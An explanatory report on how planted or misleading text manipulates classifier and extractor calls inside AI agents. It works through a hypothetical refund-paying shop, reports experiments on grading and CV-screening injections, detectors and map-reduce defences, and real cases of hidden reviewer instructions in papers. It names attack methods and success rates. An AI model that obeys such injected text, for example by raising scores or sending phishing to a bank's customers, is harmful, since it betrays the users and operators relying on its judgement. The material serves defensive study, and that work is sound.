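# What an attacker gains by manipulating the classifiers and extractors inside AI agents

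## What is a classifier subroutine in an AI agent, and who can influence it?

A language model is a program that takes text and computes which token (a word or part of a word) is likely to come next. It produces whole answers by repeating that step. Current models follow written instructions well enough that developers build them into other software. A model on its own only produces text, so developers connect it to tools, which are functions that read from or change the outside world, such as by searching a mailbox or paying a bill.

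Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, describes the usual way to connect a model to tools. The developer tells the model to write a request in a set format whenever it needs a tool, such as a mail search. Ordinary code scans the model's output for that format, runs the search and adds the results to the next prompt, which is the text the model receives. An agent program is software in which models and ordinary code carry out a task together by calling tools.

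The word "agent" has several meanings. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses it for software that prompts a model repeatedly and feeds the result of each step into the next. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows, where a developer fixes the steps in code, from agents in a narrower sense, where the model chooses the next step. In this report, "agent program" covers both workflows and agents, but the difference matters for security because the model's text can lead to an action in far fewer ways in a workflow.

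Many of the model calls inside an AI agent do small tasks. A classifier subroutine is a model call that assigns a text to one of a fixed set of categories. An extractor is one that pulls out a value, such as an amount or an address. The answer usually goes straight to code, often without anyone looking at it.

Anthropic's *Ticket routing*, a guide for companies that sort customer messages, gives several reasons to use a language model instead of older text-sorting software. A few dozen labelled examples are enough, while older methods need very large labelled collections. The developer can add or redefine a category without relabelling everything, and one model handles many languages. The model can still misread indirect requests. For example, a customer who writes about waiting more than two weeks for a parcel may be asking where it is. The guide recommends putting examples of such messages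 in the prompt. Its sample program has three categories, one of them for refunds and exchanges. The program pastes the customer's message into the prompt between a pair of tags, asks the model for its reasoning and one category, and extracts the category from the reply by simple text matching.

The guide suggests aiming for 95% accuracy on test messages. The customers who wrote those messages were presumably not trying to end up in the wrong category, so the score measures only accidental errors. A classifier that reaches 95% could still fail every time on messages from an attacker who has worked out where it goes wrong.

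### Instructions and data in one stream

The prompt in that sample combines a task written by the developer with a message written by the customer. A human clerk could easily tell them apart, but the model receives both as a single sequence of tokens. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) points out that the model processes the whole sequence in the same layers, with no hard barrier between the trusted part and the rest.

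Prompt injection looks similar to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which fix the command in advance so that the database treats whatever arrives later only as a value. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that this fix has no counterpart inside a language model, where "there is only ever 'next token'". David C concludes that developers may never be able to rule out prompt injection the way they ruled out SQL injection.

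Prompt injection, the newer problem, is text that a model was meant to read as data but follows as an instruction. In David C's example, a recruitment program asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line addressed to the model in their CV. NIST calls an injection direct when the attacker is the main user of the system, and indirect when a third party plants the text in something the system will read later, such as a web page or an email. Indirect injection often harms the user. A customer writing to a company is the user in a chat window, but a third party if a program collects messages from an inbox on the company's behalf. The mechanism is the same in both cases, and Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) drop the distinction in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*.

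Developers try to mark the boundary with tags like those in the ticket sample, labels for who is speaking, and written warnings to the model. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes these as useful practice but not a hard security boundary. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) offers an explanation. It measured how models internally represent the source of a text and found that they relied largely on how the text sounded. A passage written like a user's request registered as the user's even when its label marked it as outside material. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was weakest to 70% where it was strongest.

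OpenAI has reduced the problem by training its models to tell trusted instructions from untrusted ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the company's August figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks but on an average of 3.77% of indirect ones. The indirect rate is the relevant one for a program that reads strangers' mail, and it understates the risk because an attacker who fails can usually write again. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a body that ranks software security risks, still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem".

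*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* distinguishes an injection from a successful attack, since the model may ignore the planted instruction and do its job. A message can also produce a false result without containing an injection. If a customer lies that a vase is broken, a classifier that answers "refund" has read the message correctly.

### A shop that pays small refunds

For example, an online shop might use a program to read customer messages. A classifier returns one of four categories: refund, complaint, spam or other. An extractor returns the amount the customer asks for, in whole euros. Ordinary code then applies the shop's rules.

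| Category | Amount | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Refund | Up to €50 | Pays the refund automatically |
| Refund | Above €50 | Passes the message to staff |
| Complaint | Any or none | Passes the message to staff |
| Spam | Any or none | Archives the message |
| Other | Any or none | Sends a standard reply |

The shop could build the payment step in two ways. In version A, the money goes to the account on file for that customer. In version B, the extractor also reads an account number from the message, and the money goes there. A shop might choose version B because people change banks, and it is convenient to let them give the new account in the same message.

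The example is ordinary. *Building effective agents* lists refund requests among the queries that a program can classify and route separately, and it mentions that code can issue refunds.

A hostile message could change an agent's control flow, meaning which actions run and in what order, or its data flow, meaning which values those actions receive.

The shop's developer wrote four actions: pay, pass to staff, archive, reply. The category decides which of them runs, so a customer's text influences control flow, as it must for the program to be useful. The text cannot add a fifth action as long as the code accepts only the four categories. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues compare such designs to a "switch" statement, the programming construct that picks one branch from a fixed list. Their example is a customer-service chatbot that can fetch a link to the last order or point the user to the right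 settings page.

The amount is part of the data flow because the code passes it to the payment tool. It also affects control flow through the €50 rule. If the extractor reads a request for €80 as €45, the customer gets less than they asked for and the message never reaches a member of staff. A security check limited to the values going into the payment would miss the second effect. The agent design in *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) therefore tracks both the values that go into an action and the values that decided whether it would run.

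The account number in version B is the purer case of data flow, because it selects no branch and only fills one slot in a payment that the program was going to make anyway. Girrens and Wang describe nearly the same situation, in which a user asks an agent to pay an invoice. The agent takes exactly the steps the user wanted, but the money goes to an account that the attacker wrote on the invoice. They stress that such an attack needs no malicious instruction, and the same is true of the shop. Someone writing in a customer's name can state an account number openly, and an extractor that copies it is working correctly, so perfect resistance to prompt injection would not prevent the payment.

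An attacker can therefore still influence what an agent does within a fixed list of steps. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that a user has told to send the day's schedule to their boss. Once the assistant has committed to two steps, reading the calendar and writing to that one address, a malicious calendar entry cannot add a third step or another recipient, but it can still change the entire content of the email.

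### Who the attacker is

The shop's message form is open to the public, so the attacker can be almost anyone. The most likely attacker is a customer who wants money the shop does not owe. A stranger might also write in a customer's name, and a competitor might want complaints to be archived as spam.

The sender and the author of a text may also be different people. A genuine customer can forward a courier's notice or paste in a seller's reply, and the classifier then reads words that neither the customer nor the shop wrote. A stranger's text can also arrive in a field that few people think of as a message, such as the description of a bank transfer, which the sender fills in. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, report a case from their security firm's tests of a digital bank. A two-cent transfer was enough to plant instructions in the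 account holder's transaction history. When the account holder asked the bank's AI assistant about recent transactions, it read the description and delivered a convincing phishing message inside the bank's app.

NIST sorts attackers by whether they control the queries they send, the documents and pages a model will read, part of the training data, or the model itself. The shop's attacker controls at most the first two. The attacker can still word a message freely, send many messages, and learn something about which branch the code took from whether the result is a refund, a standard reply or silence. It seems prudent to assume that the attacker also knows the four categories and the €50 limit, since regular customers could probably guess both.

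Everything else is assumed safe: the code and its rules, the developer's part of the prompt, the model, the tools, the staff and the account on file. Girrens and Wang also trust the system's configuration and its user's request, but they allow their attacker more, including control over some of the tools and over the tool descriptions given to the model. A shop that wrote its own four tools can reasonably exclude that kind of control. Data poisoning, or planting material in training data or stored records to change later answers, would break the assumption that the model is safe.

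The assumption about the account on file matters most, because it makes version A safer. In version A, a stranger who triggers a false refund in someone else's name gains nothing, since the money goes to the real customer. A dishonest customer is paid into an account the shop can trace. If a thief with a stolen password can change the account on the shop's website, version A differs from version B only by that extra step.

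### Where the damage can stop

A hostile message that works can lead to three different outcomes.

The mildest outcome is a wrong answer that has no further effect. For example, the extractor may read a claim for €300 as €200. Both figures are above the limit, so the message still goes to a member of staff, who sees the right amount.

In the next outcome, the program misuses an action it already contains. A customer with no claim receives €40, a serious complaint goes to the archive, or, in version B, the money goes to a stranger. Every line of code ran as the developer wrote it. Security engineers have long called a program like this a confused deputy, because someone with less authority tricks it into using its authority for them. David C suggests thinking of language models as inherently confusable deputies and limiting what they can do when confused.

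The last outcome is an action nobody wrote into the program, such as mailing the customer list to an outside address. NIST mentions data theft and arbitrary code execution as risks for agents in general. The shop as described offers no obvious route to either, because the model passes the code only a category and a whole number, plus an account number in version B, and none of these can specify a new tool.

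Small changes to the design could open such a route. The classifier in *Ticket routing* also returns its reasoning as free text, which the sample code keeps separate from the category. If a developer passed that reasoning to a second model that can call tools, the customer's words could go with it. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* warns that injections often depend on free text moving downstream like this, and recommends fixed categories and formats between steps. A developer might also skip the intermediate code and let a single model both read the messages and call the tools, although it would be safer to have a model without tools do the reading. David C's rule of thumb for that case is to assume the worst that an attacker with direct access to the tools could do. For the shop, that includes refunds far above €50, because the skipped code enforced that limit.

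## How easily can outside text change the answer?

Researchers usually measure how much a planted passage changes a model's answer by giving the model the same document with and without the passage. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that reach their stated goal. Rates from different experiments are hard to compare because each team chooses its own goal. Some count any rise in a score, while others require a CV to move up a whole category.

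The passage can give the model an order, which makes it a prompt injection. It can also mislead the model's judgement without giving an order, as flattery or an invented job might mislead a person. Many defences look for orders, so they can miss text that only misleads.

### Text that gives an order

*Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) describes a small test on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. The researchers took 100 essays by ninth-grade pupils and added a sentence demanding the top mark to each. Scores rose by an average of 6.43 points on a 27-point scale, and every essay gained at least 2 points. The grading prompt contained no warning about such text, so these figures are for an unprotected system.

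Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026), in *Important You should give me full credits!*, ran a larger experiment with newer models. They collected 100 real student answers to each of 30 questions and had five models grade them with and without planted text. Their attacker is a student who submits an answer once, without knowing the questions in advance or which model will grade it, so the same passage has to work for any question and any model. Across all models and methods, the score rose in 56.9% of cases.

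The models differed widely. When the passage was a handwritten order, Google's Gemini 3 Flash raised the score for 84% to 91% of answers, depending on the set of questions, and GPT-5 mini did so for 64% to 99%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised the score for fewer than 10% of answers on every set and sometimes marked the tampered answers slightly lower than the originals. Graders can vary between runs without tampering, but that probably explains little of the effect, because scores moved by less than 1% when the team re-marked untouched answers with a warning added to the prompt.

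### Text that misleads without an order

Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, compared orders with misleading text. They asked two models to rank pools of ten synthetic CVs for an IT support job. In each of 100 rounds, one CV contained an extra sentence that either praised the candidate in general terms, without adding any qualification, or ordered the model to rate the candidate above everyone else. In some pools all ten candidates had equal experience, and in others half had ten years and half had five. The table gives the share of rounds in which the CV rose above the rank it had without the sentence.

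| Model and candidate | Praise | Order |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, all candidates equal | 86.2% | 85.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, less experienced candidate in a mixed pool | 41.0% | 93.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini, all candidates equal | 7.4% | 59.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini, less experienced candidate in a mixed pool | 6.8% | 45.6% |

Praise added to a CV had little effect on GPT-4o-mini, but the model often followed an added instruction. When the candidates were equal, both affected DeepSeek-V3.2 about equally. In a pool of ten identical CVs, one sentence of praise raised a candidate by 4.2 places. The most a candidate can climb is about 4.5 places on average, because the average starting point is the middle. The advantage depended on the sentence being unusual, and with DeepSeek-V3.2 it shrank towards zero once about 80% of the CVs contained it.

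False information can change a model's answer more often than direct orders do. *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (Mu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested a program that screens job candidates. Like the shop's classifier, the model had to choose from a fixed list, in this case no match, potential match or strong match. The test used 150 pairs of real job adverts and LinkedIn profiles, and an attack succeeded if the model put the candidate in a higher category than before. On Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, direct orders succeeded 17.9% of the time, invented work experience 26.8% and hidden keywords 9.2%. The most effective text, which succeeded 49.0% of the time, combined orders with a false announcement that the employer had relaxed the requirements. Success rates were higher on Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, but the four methods ranked in the same order.

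Outside text can also mislead a model with false examples. Li and colleagues added a long series of invented grading decisions, all giving full marks, to the student's answer. This was the strongest of their three methods overall, and it worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had resisted the orders.

Ordinary persuasion can also change a model's answer. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) tested seven persuasion techniques, which appealed to logic, emotion or credibility, on models that were judging maths solutions. The techniques raised scores although they had nothing to do with the maths, and they still worked when the model compared two solutions. Job applicants who hide text in their CVs also seem to rely mostly on text without instructions. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that over 90% of the hidden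 injections in about 197,000 real CVs contained no explicit instruction.

None of these experiments tested an extractor like the shop's, which copies an amount or an account number out of a message. The rates for categories and scores may not apply to it, since copying a number requires less judgement than grading an essay.

### How much the model and the attacker matter

The same model can be far easier to sway when it reasons less, that is, when it writes out less intermediate working before it answers. In Mu and colleagues' screening test, averaged over orders and misleading text, GPT-5 mini moved about 95% of the CVs up when set to minimal reasoning. At the high setting, it moved up between 17% and 26%, depending on where the text appeared in the CV. The larger GPT-5, also at minimal reasoning, moved up about 91%, so size alone gave little protection.

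*Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern across 34 models. Reasoning made most of them harder to attack, though not some of the smallest, and size made no consistent difference. The benchmark covers ten situations in which an agent reads hostile text. It is based on a list of attack goals that includes overriding classifications, such as getting a real software flaw marked as safe, and manipulating structured outputs such as scores and rankings. In one situation, a financial adviser program reads a document about a dubious company and fills in a recommendation field, which the attacker wants to be positive.

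The researchers collected attacks through an online game in which 947 players made 194,331 different attempts, about 11,000 of which succeeded. They ran the 210 strongest repeatedly against every model and scored each result from 0 to 1 by how close it came to the attacker's goal. With reasoning switched on, xAI's Grok 4 averaged 0.20, GPT-5 0.28, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.36 and Qwen3 32B 0.59. These averages combine the financial adviser with nine other situations, including leaked instructions and unauthorised emails, so they are more useful for choosing a model than for estimating how often an attack would change a recommendation.

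The benchmark also shows how much success rates depend on the choice of attacks. The 210 selected attacks had an average success rate of 0.56 across the models in the game, while the weaker attacks that the team released publicly averaged 0.18. A developer who tested only with the public set could easily think a model is much safer than it is.

### Can anyone test whether a judgement is sound?

In May 2026, Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, proposed a standard for judgements that depend on outside text, which they call Judgment Integrity. Let *q* be the user's request, *d* the outside material that the agent has to read, and *J(q, d)* the agent's decision. Let *δ* be some added text that is irrelevant to the task, meaning that it would not change the answer a correct reasoner would give. The agent meets the standard if, for every such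 *δ*,

*J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)*

where ⊕ stands for adding the text to the material. In one of their examples, an agent reviews a scientific paper that contains praise of itself. The praise does not change the paper's technical contribution, so it should not change the review either.

A tester can check this equation on examples, and the experiments on CVs and grading already do something close to that. Baxi and colleagues' sentence of praise adds no qualifications, so if adding it to a CV systematically helps the candidate, the model violates the equation. However, the definition covers every possible irrelevant text, and no finite number of tests can show that a model would ignore them all. Models can also give different answers to the same input, so a tester would have to run each version many times and compare how often each answer appears. The tester would also have to measure accuracy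 separately, because a classifier that answered "refund" to every message would satisfy the equation.

Deciding which text is irrelevant can be harder. It is fairly easy for a maths solution, because nothing the author says about it changes whether it is right, but less clear for a CV, because experienced recruiters can disagree about who the best candidate is.

The standard is hardest to apply to lies, such as the customer's lie about a broken vase. If the correct answer depends on the actual vase, the lie is irrelevant and the classifier should ignore it, but it can't, because it sees only the message. If the correct answer depends on the message, the lie is relevant, and a classifier that answers "refund" has met the standard. The invented work experience in Mu and colleagues' paper raises the same problem. The standard therefore seems testable for flattery and planted orders, but of little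 use for false claims that the model cannot check.

Qu and colleagues point out that restricting an agent's tools does not solve the problem. A paper can lead an agent to review it too favourably without causing any unauthorised tool calls.

### What training, warnings and detectors achieve

Training has made some recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.6, much harder to command. Claude resisted more than 90% of the orders in the grading experiment. But misleading text, in the form of Li and colleagues' invented grading examples, still raised 40.1% of its scores, even with a warning in the prompt. This is roughly what we would expect if the training mainly teaches models to recognise orders from the wrong source.

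The easiest defence to add is a warning in the prompt. Mu and colleagues added a single rule telling the model to reject anyone who tried to cheat. It cut the attack success rate from about 91% to 46% on GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and from about 95% to 32% on GPT-5 mini. In their comparison of defences, the rule lowered the success rate by 10.1 points but raised false rejections of honest applicants by 12.5%. Training a model to point out foreign instructions did slightly better, lowering the success rate by 15.4 points and raising false rejections by 10.4%. Using both lowered the success rate by 26.3 points.

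Another option is a detector, a separate model that screens text before the main model reads it. Li and colleagues compared warnings with one called PIGuard. The table shows the share of answers whose score still rose, first with a warning and then with PIGuard.

| Grader | Handwritten orders | Orders refined by another model | Invented examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.3% / 0.8% | 3.6% / 0.5% | 40.1% / 15.6% |
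| GPT-5 mini | 54.0% / 6.3% | 40.7% / 3.4% | 72.8% / 14.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.3% / 22.2% | 18.2% / 17.3% | 56.3% / 23.0% |

PIGuard did better than the warning in every case and raised few false alarms. Its figures somewhat overstate how well it works, though, because they assume that a student whose answer it blocks still gets the score the honest answer deserved. In practice, someone would have to remove the planted text or grade the answer by hand.

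Detectors also have trouble with attacks that look unfamiliar. PIGuard caught 94% of the handwritten orders and 78% of the invented examples, while a second detector caught 96% of the orders but only 3% of the examples. Zhang and colleagues found that general-purpose detectors did poorly on real CVs, partly because a few planted words are easy to miss in a long document. Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) write in *PIArena* that many defences that first looked effective turned out to be less robust on more varied data and attacks. Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) write in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* that attackers who adapt to a particular defence can reliably get past detectors, warnings and similar measures.

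In November 2026, Zorz reported in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that agents retrained on a larger set of attacks were easier to hijack in three of four tests. The underlying study, *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), supports a narrower conclusion. The team used two automated tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, to collect injections that worked against two small models. They then retrained each model on each tool's collection, using two training methods, which gave four comparisons. They tested the retrained agents on 40 tasks with three unfamiliar kinds of attack and recorded the worst result for each agent.

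Only one of the four comparisons showed a large difference. It used the model Qwen3-4B, for which PISmith had collected 7,132 injections and RL-Hammer 4,282. After retraining by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes, the agent trained on the larger collection failed on 19 of the 40 tasks, and the agent trained on the smaller one failed on 11. In the other three comparisons, the agents differed by one or two tasks, and in one of these the agent trained on the larger collection did better. The two collections also came from different tools, so size was not the only difference between them. Both agents in each pair had been retrained, so the comparison is not evidence that retraining is worse than no retraining.

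He and colleagues think the explanation is a lack of variety. Once a tool finds a trick that works, it tends to reword that trick instead of looking for another, so an agent can train on thousands of attacks and learn to resist only a few kinds. As evidence, they found that the collections soon stopped adding new kinds of attack. When they rewarded the tool for finding new kinds and also changed the retraining, the strongest attacks succeeded on at most 10% of the 40 tasks.

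The experiments measured hijacked actions rather than wrong categories, but the lesson about variety probably applies to classifiers too. They also showed that making a model more resistant can make it less useful. Llama 3.1 8B completed 40% of ordinary tasks before the standard retraining and between 15% and 30% afterwards.

### Injections on the live web

Laboratory rates are a poor guide to how often a program will meet an attack. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, published in April 2026, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang searched 1.2 billion web addresses from about half of an October 2025 public web archive. They looked for almost 4,000 phrases typical of injections, checked the matches, partly by hand, and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million. Results from two other search services brought the total to about 15,400 injections on 11,700 pages.

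Many of the people who planted these injections were not attackers in the usual sense. Site operators wrote 81% of the injections in the archive, and visitors' comments accounted for only 2%. Most of the rest were in material that others had supplied, such as job adverts. In the full collection, roughly 4,000 injections were meant to protect a site's content from AI systems, 3,000 to expose automated visitors, and 1,500 to improve someone's reputation. Others were meant only to disrupt any model that read them. Copying was common, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of the cases.

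These injections rarely worked. The researchers ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing them. The models complied in at most 8% of cases, with the highest rates among smaller models that received the page as plain text. When the input preserved the page's structure, compliance was between 0.2% and 1.1%. The low rates are not very surprising, because the injections were generic and not tailored to any particular program. An attacker who knows the shop's four categories and its €50 limit could do better.

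Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections they found tried to override the model's task directly, but they searched for phrases that do this, so they could have missed misleading text that gives no instructions. Zhang and colleagues looked for any text in CVs that a human reader could not see, and most of what they found contained no instructions. Misleading text on web pages could therefore be much more common than the reported eight pages per million.

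### Why designers assume full control

Nikolić and colleagues design their defence on the assumption that once an attacker's text enters a model's input, the attacker can make the model output anything. They call this assumption deliberately strong and argue that it fits the evidence, because researchers have demonstrated successful injections through many different channels.

The measurements give further reasons to accept it. A success rate applies only to the attacks, model and settings tested. A developer cannot know whether the next attacker will be better, and a shop that switched GPT-5 mini to minimal reasoning to save money might not realise that this made the classifier far easier to manipulate. A design that stays safe when the model's answer is wrong does not depend on those details. It also protects against lies and flattery, because it works whatever the reason for the wrong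 answer.

An attacker can also try repeatedly. OpenAI's average success rate for indirect attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol is 3.77%. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 18 at that rate for an even chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, since a message that fails once may fail every time, but an attacker can change the wording, and sending 18 messages to a shop costs almost nothing.

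Taken literally, though, the assumption overstates what attackers can do. Baxi and colleagues ordered GPT-4o-mini to put one candidate above all the others, but in a pool of equal candidates that candidate rose by only 2.4 places on average and did not rise at all in about 40% of rounds. The assumption also doesn't hold equally for all models. In the grading experiment, handwritten orders raised every score that Llama 3.1 8B gave, but fewer than 10% of those from Claude Sonnet 4.6.

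For the shop, full control means that any message could trigger a refund of up to €50. Assuming this is sensible when setting the limit, but it would overestimate the shop's losses, because most customers are honest and many attacks fail.

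## What harm follows when only the answer is wrong?

Many programs that read outside text never act on it. A shopping site might show its customers a summary of product reviews, or a recruiter might see a ranked list of applicants. If the program has no tool an attacker could misuse, the attacker can only make the answer wrong. The harm depends on how many documents go into the answer and what people do with it.

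### Reading each document separately

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a design that limits how wrong such an answer can be. They call it map-reduce, after a standard method of splitting a calculation across many computers. In the map step, the program makes a separate model call for each document. Each call receives only that document, cannot use tools, and returns a narrow value such as yes or no, a number, or an item from a fixed list. In the reduce step, the program combines these values. Ordinary code can do this, and so can a second model if the values are too narrow to carry an instruction.

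An attacker who fully controls one document controls one value. The other calls don't include the attacker's text, so their outputs don't change.

In their first example, a user asks an agent to find this month's invoices among some files and email them to the accounting department. If one model read all the files, a malicious file could tell it to send private documents to the attacker. With map-reduce, a separate model call decides whether each file is an invoice, so the malicious file can only get itself wrongly counted as one. The program still sends an email, but the user asked for that email. The protection depends on the last model attaching the files without reading them, since otherwise the malicious text would reach a model that can send email.

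Beurer-Kellner and colleagues add that the attacker could have achieved the same thing by replacing the file with a real invoice. In their other cases, they check whether the attacker could have got the same result from an ordinary document that the model reads correctly. If so, the attacker gained nothing by manipulating the model.

Their second case is a program that recommends products from customer reviews. If all the reviews go into one prompt, a single review can include an instruction to recommend a different product. In the safer version, each call reads one review and fills in a few fixed categories, such as whether the price is good or the product is easy to use. Code then adds up the results and lists the best products. A malicious review can still earn a good result in every category, but so can a glowing review that contains no instructions to the model. The drawback is that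 someone has to choose the categories beforehand, and a shopper who doesn't know the product may miss an important one.

The third case is a program that ranks CVs. A separate model call turns each CV into a score or a few facts, such as years of experience and highest degree. A candidate can still inflate their own score, as they could with a better-looking CV, but cannot make the model ignore everyone who worked for a certain company. The other candidates keep their scores but can drop in the ranking. If the recruiter sees only the top ten, each candidate who cheats their way onto the list pushes somebody else off it.

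### Where the same-result test fails

The CV case depends on what counts as a better CV. A candidate with three years of experience could wait seven years and truthfully write "ten", or lie and write "ten" today, which takes no effort. If a CV with that lie counts as better, the design passes the test, but only because the program was already easy to fool. Attacking the model then adds no new danger, but the ranking may still be worthless.

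An open lie on a CV carries some risk, because the recruiter can read it, ask about it in an interview and check it with a former employer. Text hidden in white letters carries less risk, because it raises the score while the visible CV stays honest. Manipulation then gets the candidate something that an ordinary lie would not, so the test fails. Showing the recruiter the extracted figure next to the CV would help, because they could then notice that the program counted ten years where the page shows three.

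Sometimes the open route is also almost free. Gal (2026) reports in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* that rewording only a paper's abstract improved the reviews that models gave it, although the science stayed the same. The rewording took about five minutes, cost about $1 per paper, and is hard to tell apart from normal editing. The strongest version succeeded about 38% of the time, and more than half the time when the first AI review had recommended rejection. An author who can do this has little need for hidden instructions, so the design would pass the test even though its reviews are unreliable.

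It isn't always clear when such a change counts as manipulation. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 230 publications and institutional records, points out that clearer writing can improve both a paper and its review. But in one experiment it describes, researchers kept the evidence fixed and repeatedly rewrote the presentation in response to an AI reviewer's comments. Scores rose by an average of 1.21 points out of ten, and some criticisms disappeared although the underlying weaknesses remained.

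The test also compares one document with one document. If documents are cheap to produce, an attacker can submit hundreds, and the design doesn't prevent this. A shop can make each review more expensive by accepting reviews only from people who bought the product.

### How far five reviews can move an average

Suppose a product has 100 reviews on a scale from 1 to 5, with an average of 3.0. An attacker controls five of them, all of which a model had rated 3. If the program reads each review separately, the attacker can at most raise those five ratings to 5. The total goes from 300 to 310, and the average from 3.0 to 3.1.

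The largest possible increase is the share of reviews the attacker controls multiplied by the distance from those reviews' old rating to the top of the scale. Here that is 5% of 2 points, or 0.1 points.

| Reviews the attacker controls, all rated 3 | Highest average, read separately |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.02 |
| 5 | 3.10 |
| 25 | 3.50 |
| 50 | 4.00 |

If the program puts all 100 reviews into one prompt, this limit no longer applies. One of the attacker's five reviews could contain an instruction about the whole set, which may let the attacker set any average from 1 to 5. A resistant model might ignore the instruction, but the result now depends on the model rather than on how many reviews the attacker wrote.

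Nikolić and colleagues reach the same conclusion for agents that browse the web. They define aggregate manipulation as distorting a judgement based on many inputs, such as ratings or comments. In their design, a separate model call with a fresh context reads each piece of outside text, so an instruction to treat all of a competitor's reviews as negative is visible only while the model reads the review that contains it. An attacker would have to control a substantial fraction of the inputs to distort the overall result reliably.

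The limit depends on how the program combines the values. If the code doesn't check that ratings lie between 1 and 5, one review that produces a rating of 10,000 would push the average above 100. One false review can also change the answer to some questions. If the program reports whether any customer has mentioned a fire, a single review that falsely mentions one changes the answer from no to yes. Changing it from yes to no is much harder, because a seller who wants to hide a real fire would have to manipulate the review that mentions it, which somebody else wrote.

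Even a small change can matter when products have similar average ratings. An increase of 0.1 would move this product ahead of a rival with an average of 3.05, and many shoppers look only at the first few results. A weakness of reading reviews separately is that the model cannot notice that five of them use nearly the same words. Ordinary code could compare the texts before the model reads them.

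Nikolić and colleagues also consider an attacker who corrupts a single value, such as whether a software fault is marked as critical. They argue that this usually makes the agent less useful but doesn't violate security, unless the attacker can use the value for some further goal. This seems right about the agent, which still does only what its user allowed. But a team that reads "not critical" may leave a serious fault unrepaired, which is harmful even if it doesn't count as a security violation.

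### Papers with instructions for the reviewer

A single document has little influence on an average across 100, but many programs judge each document separately. This prevents the attacker's text from affecting judgements about other documents, but it doesn't protect the judgement about the attacker's own document.

Peer review is the best-documented case. In July 2025 *Nikkei Asia* reported hidden instructions to AI reviewers in 17 research papers, whose lead authors came from 14 institutions (quoted in Schneier, *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers*). Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, found 18 such papers. Ten contained only a demand for a positive review, while three contained a detailed outline of strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention. Many used identical wording, which suggests that authors copied it from one another.

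One author defended the practice as a way to catch reviewers who use AI against the rules. Lin finds this hard to believe, because an instruction that did not favour the author would catch them just as well. Lin also thinks the true number of cases is higher, since authors can remove the text before making a paper public.

Such text has since appeared in a journal. *More AI Prompts Found in Journal Papers* (Jones, 2026) describes an October 2026 article in *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering* that still contained instructions to write a positive review and leave out anything negative. The publisher, Taylor & Francis, investigated and retracted it, according to *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (Times Higher Education, 2026). *‘Give this paper a good review’* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports a second case. Nick Brown, a researcher who looks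 for misconduct, found a tiny instruction in a figure in a preprint, a version shared before formal publication. The journal version did not contain it, which fits Lin's suspicion.

None of this shows that the instructions worked. The retracted article may have been accepted because of human reviews, and in Lin's test, hidden instructions had no effect when the user explicitly asked the model for criticism. Wang and colleagues conclude that evidence of manipulation changing official decisions "remains limited".

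Conference organisers have provided better evidence that hidden text can change what real reviewers submit. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) assigned some reviewers to a policy that banned AI, which all of them had agreed to. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers checked compliance. For each paper, they drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction in the file telling any model to include both in its review. They found 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had broken the rule. A person inspected every flagged review, and the organisers put the chance of even one false accusation at 0.0001. They rejected 497 papers connected to 398 of these reviewers.

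The reviewers were assessing real papers, not taking part in a laboratory test. They used a model anyway and submitted text that a hidden instruction had partly determined. However, a model may add a harmless phrase more readily than it changes its verdict, and Agarwal and colleagues did not measure any effect on scores. The 795 reviews are also only those the check caught, so we can't infer from them how often hidden instructions work.

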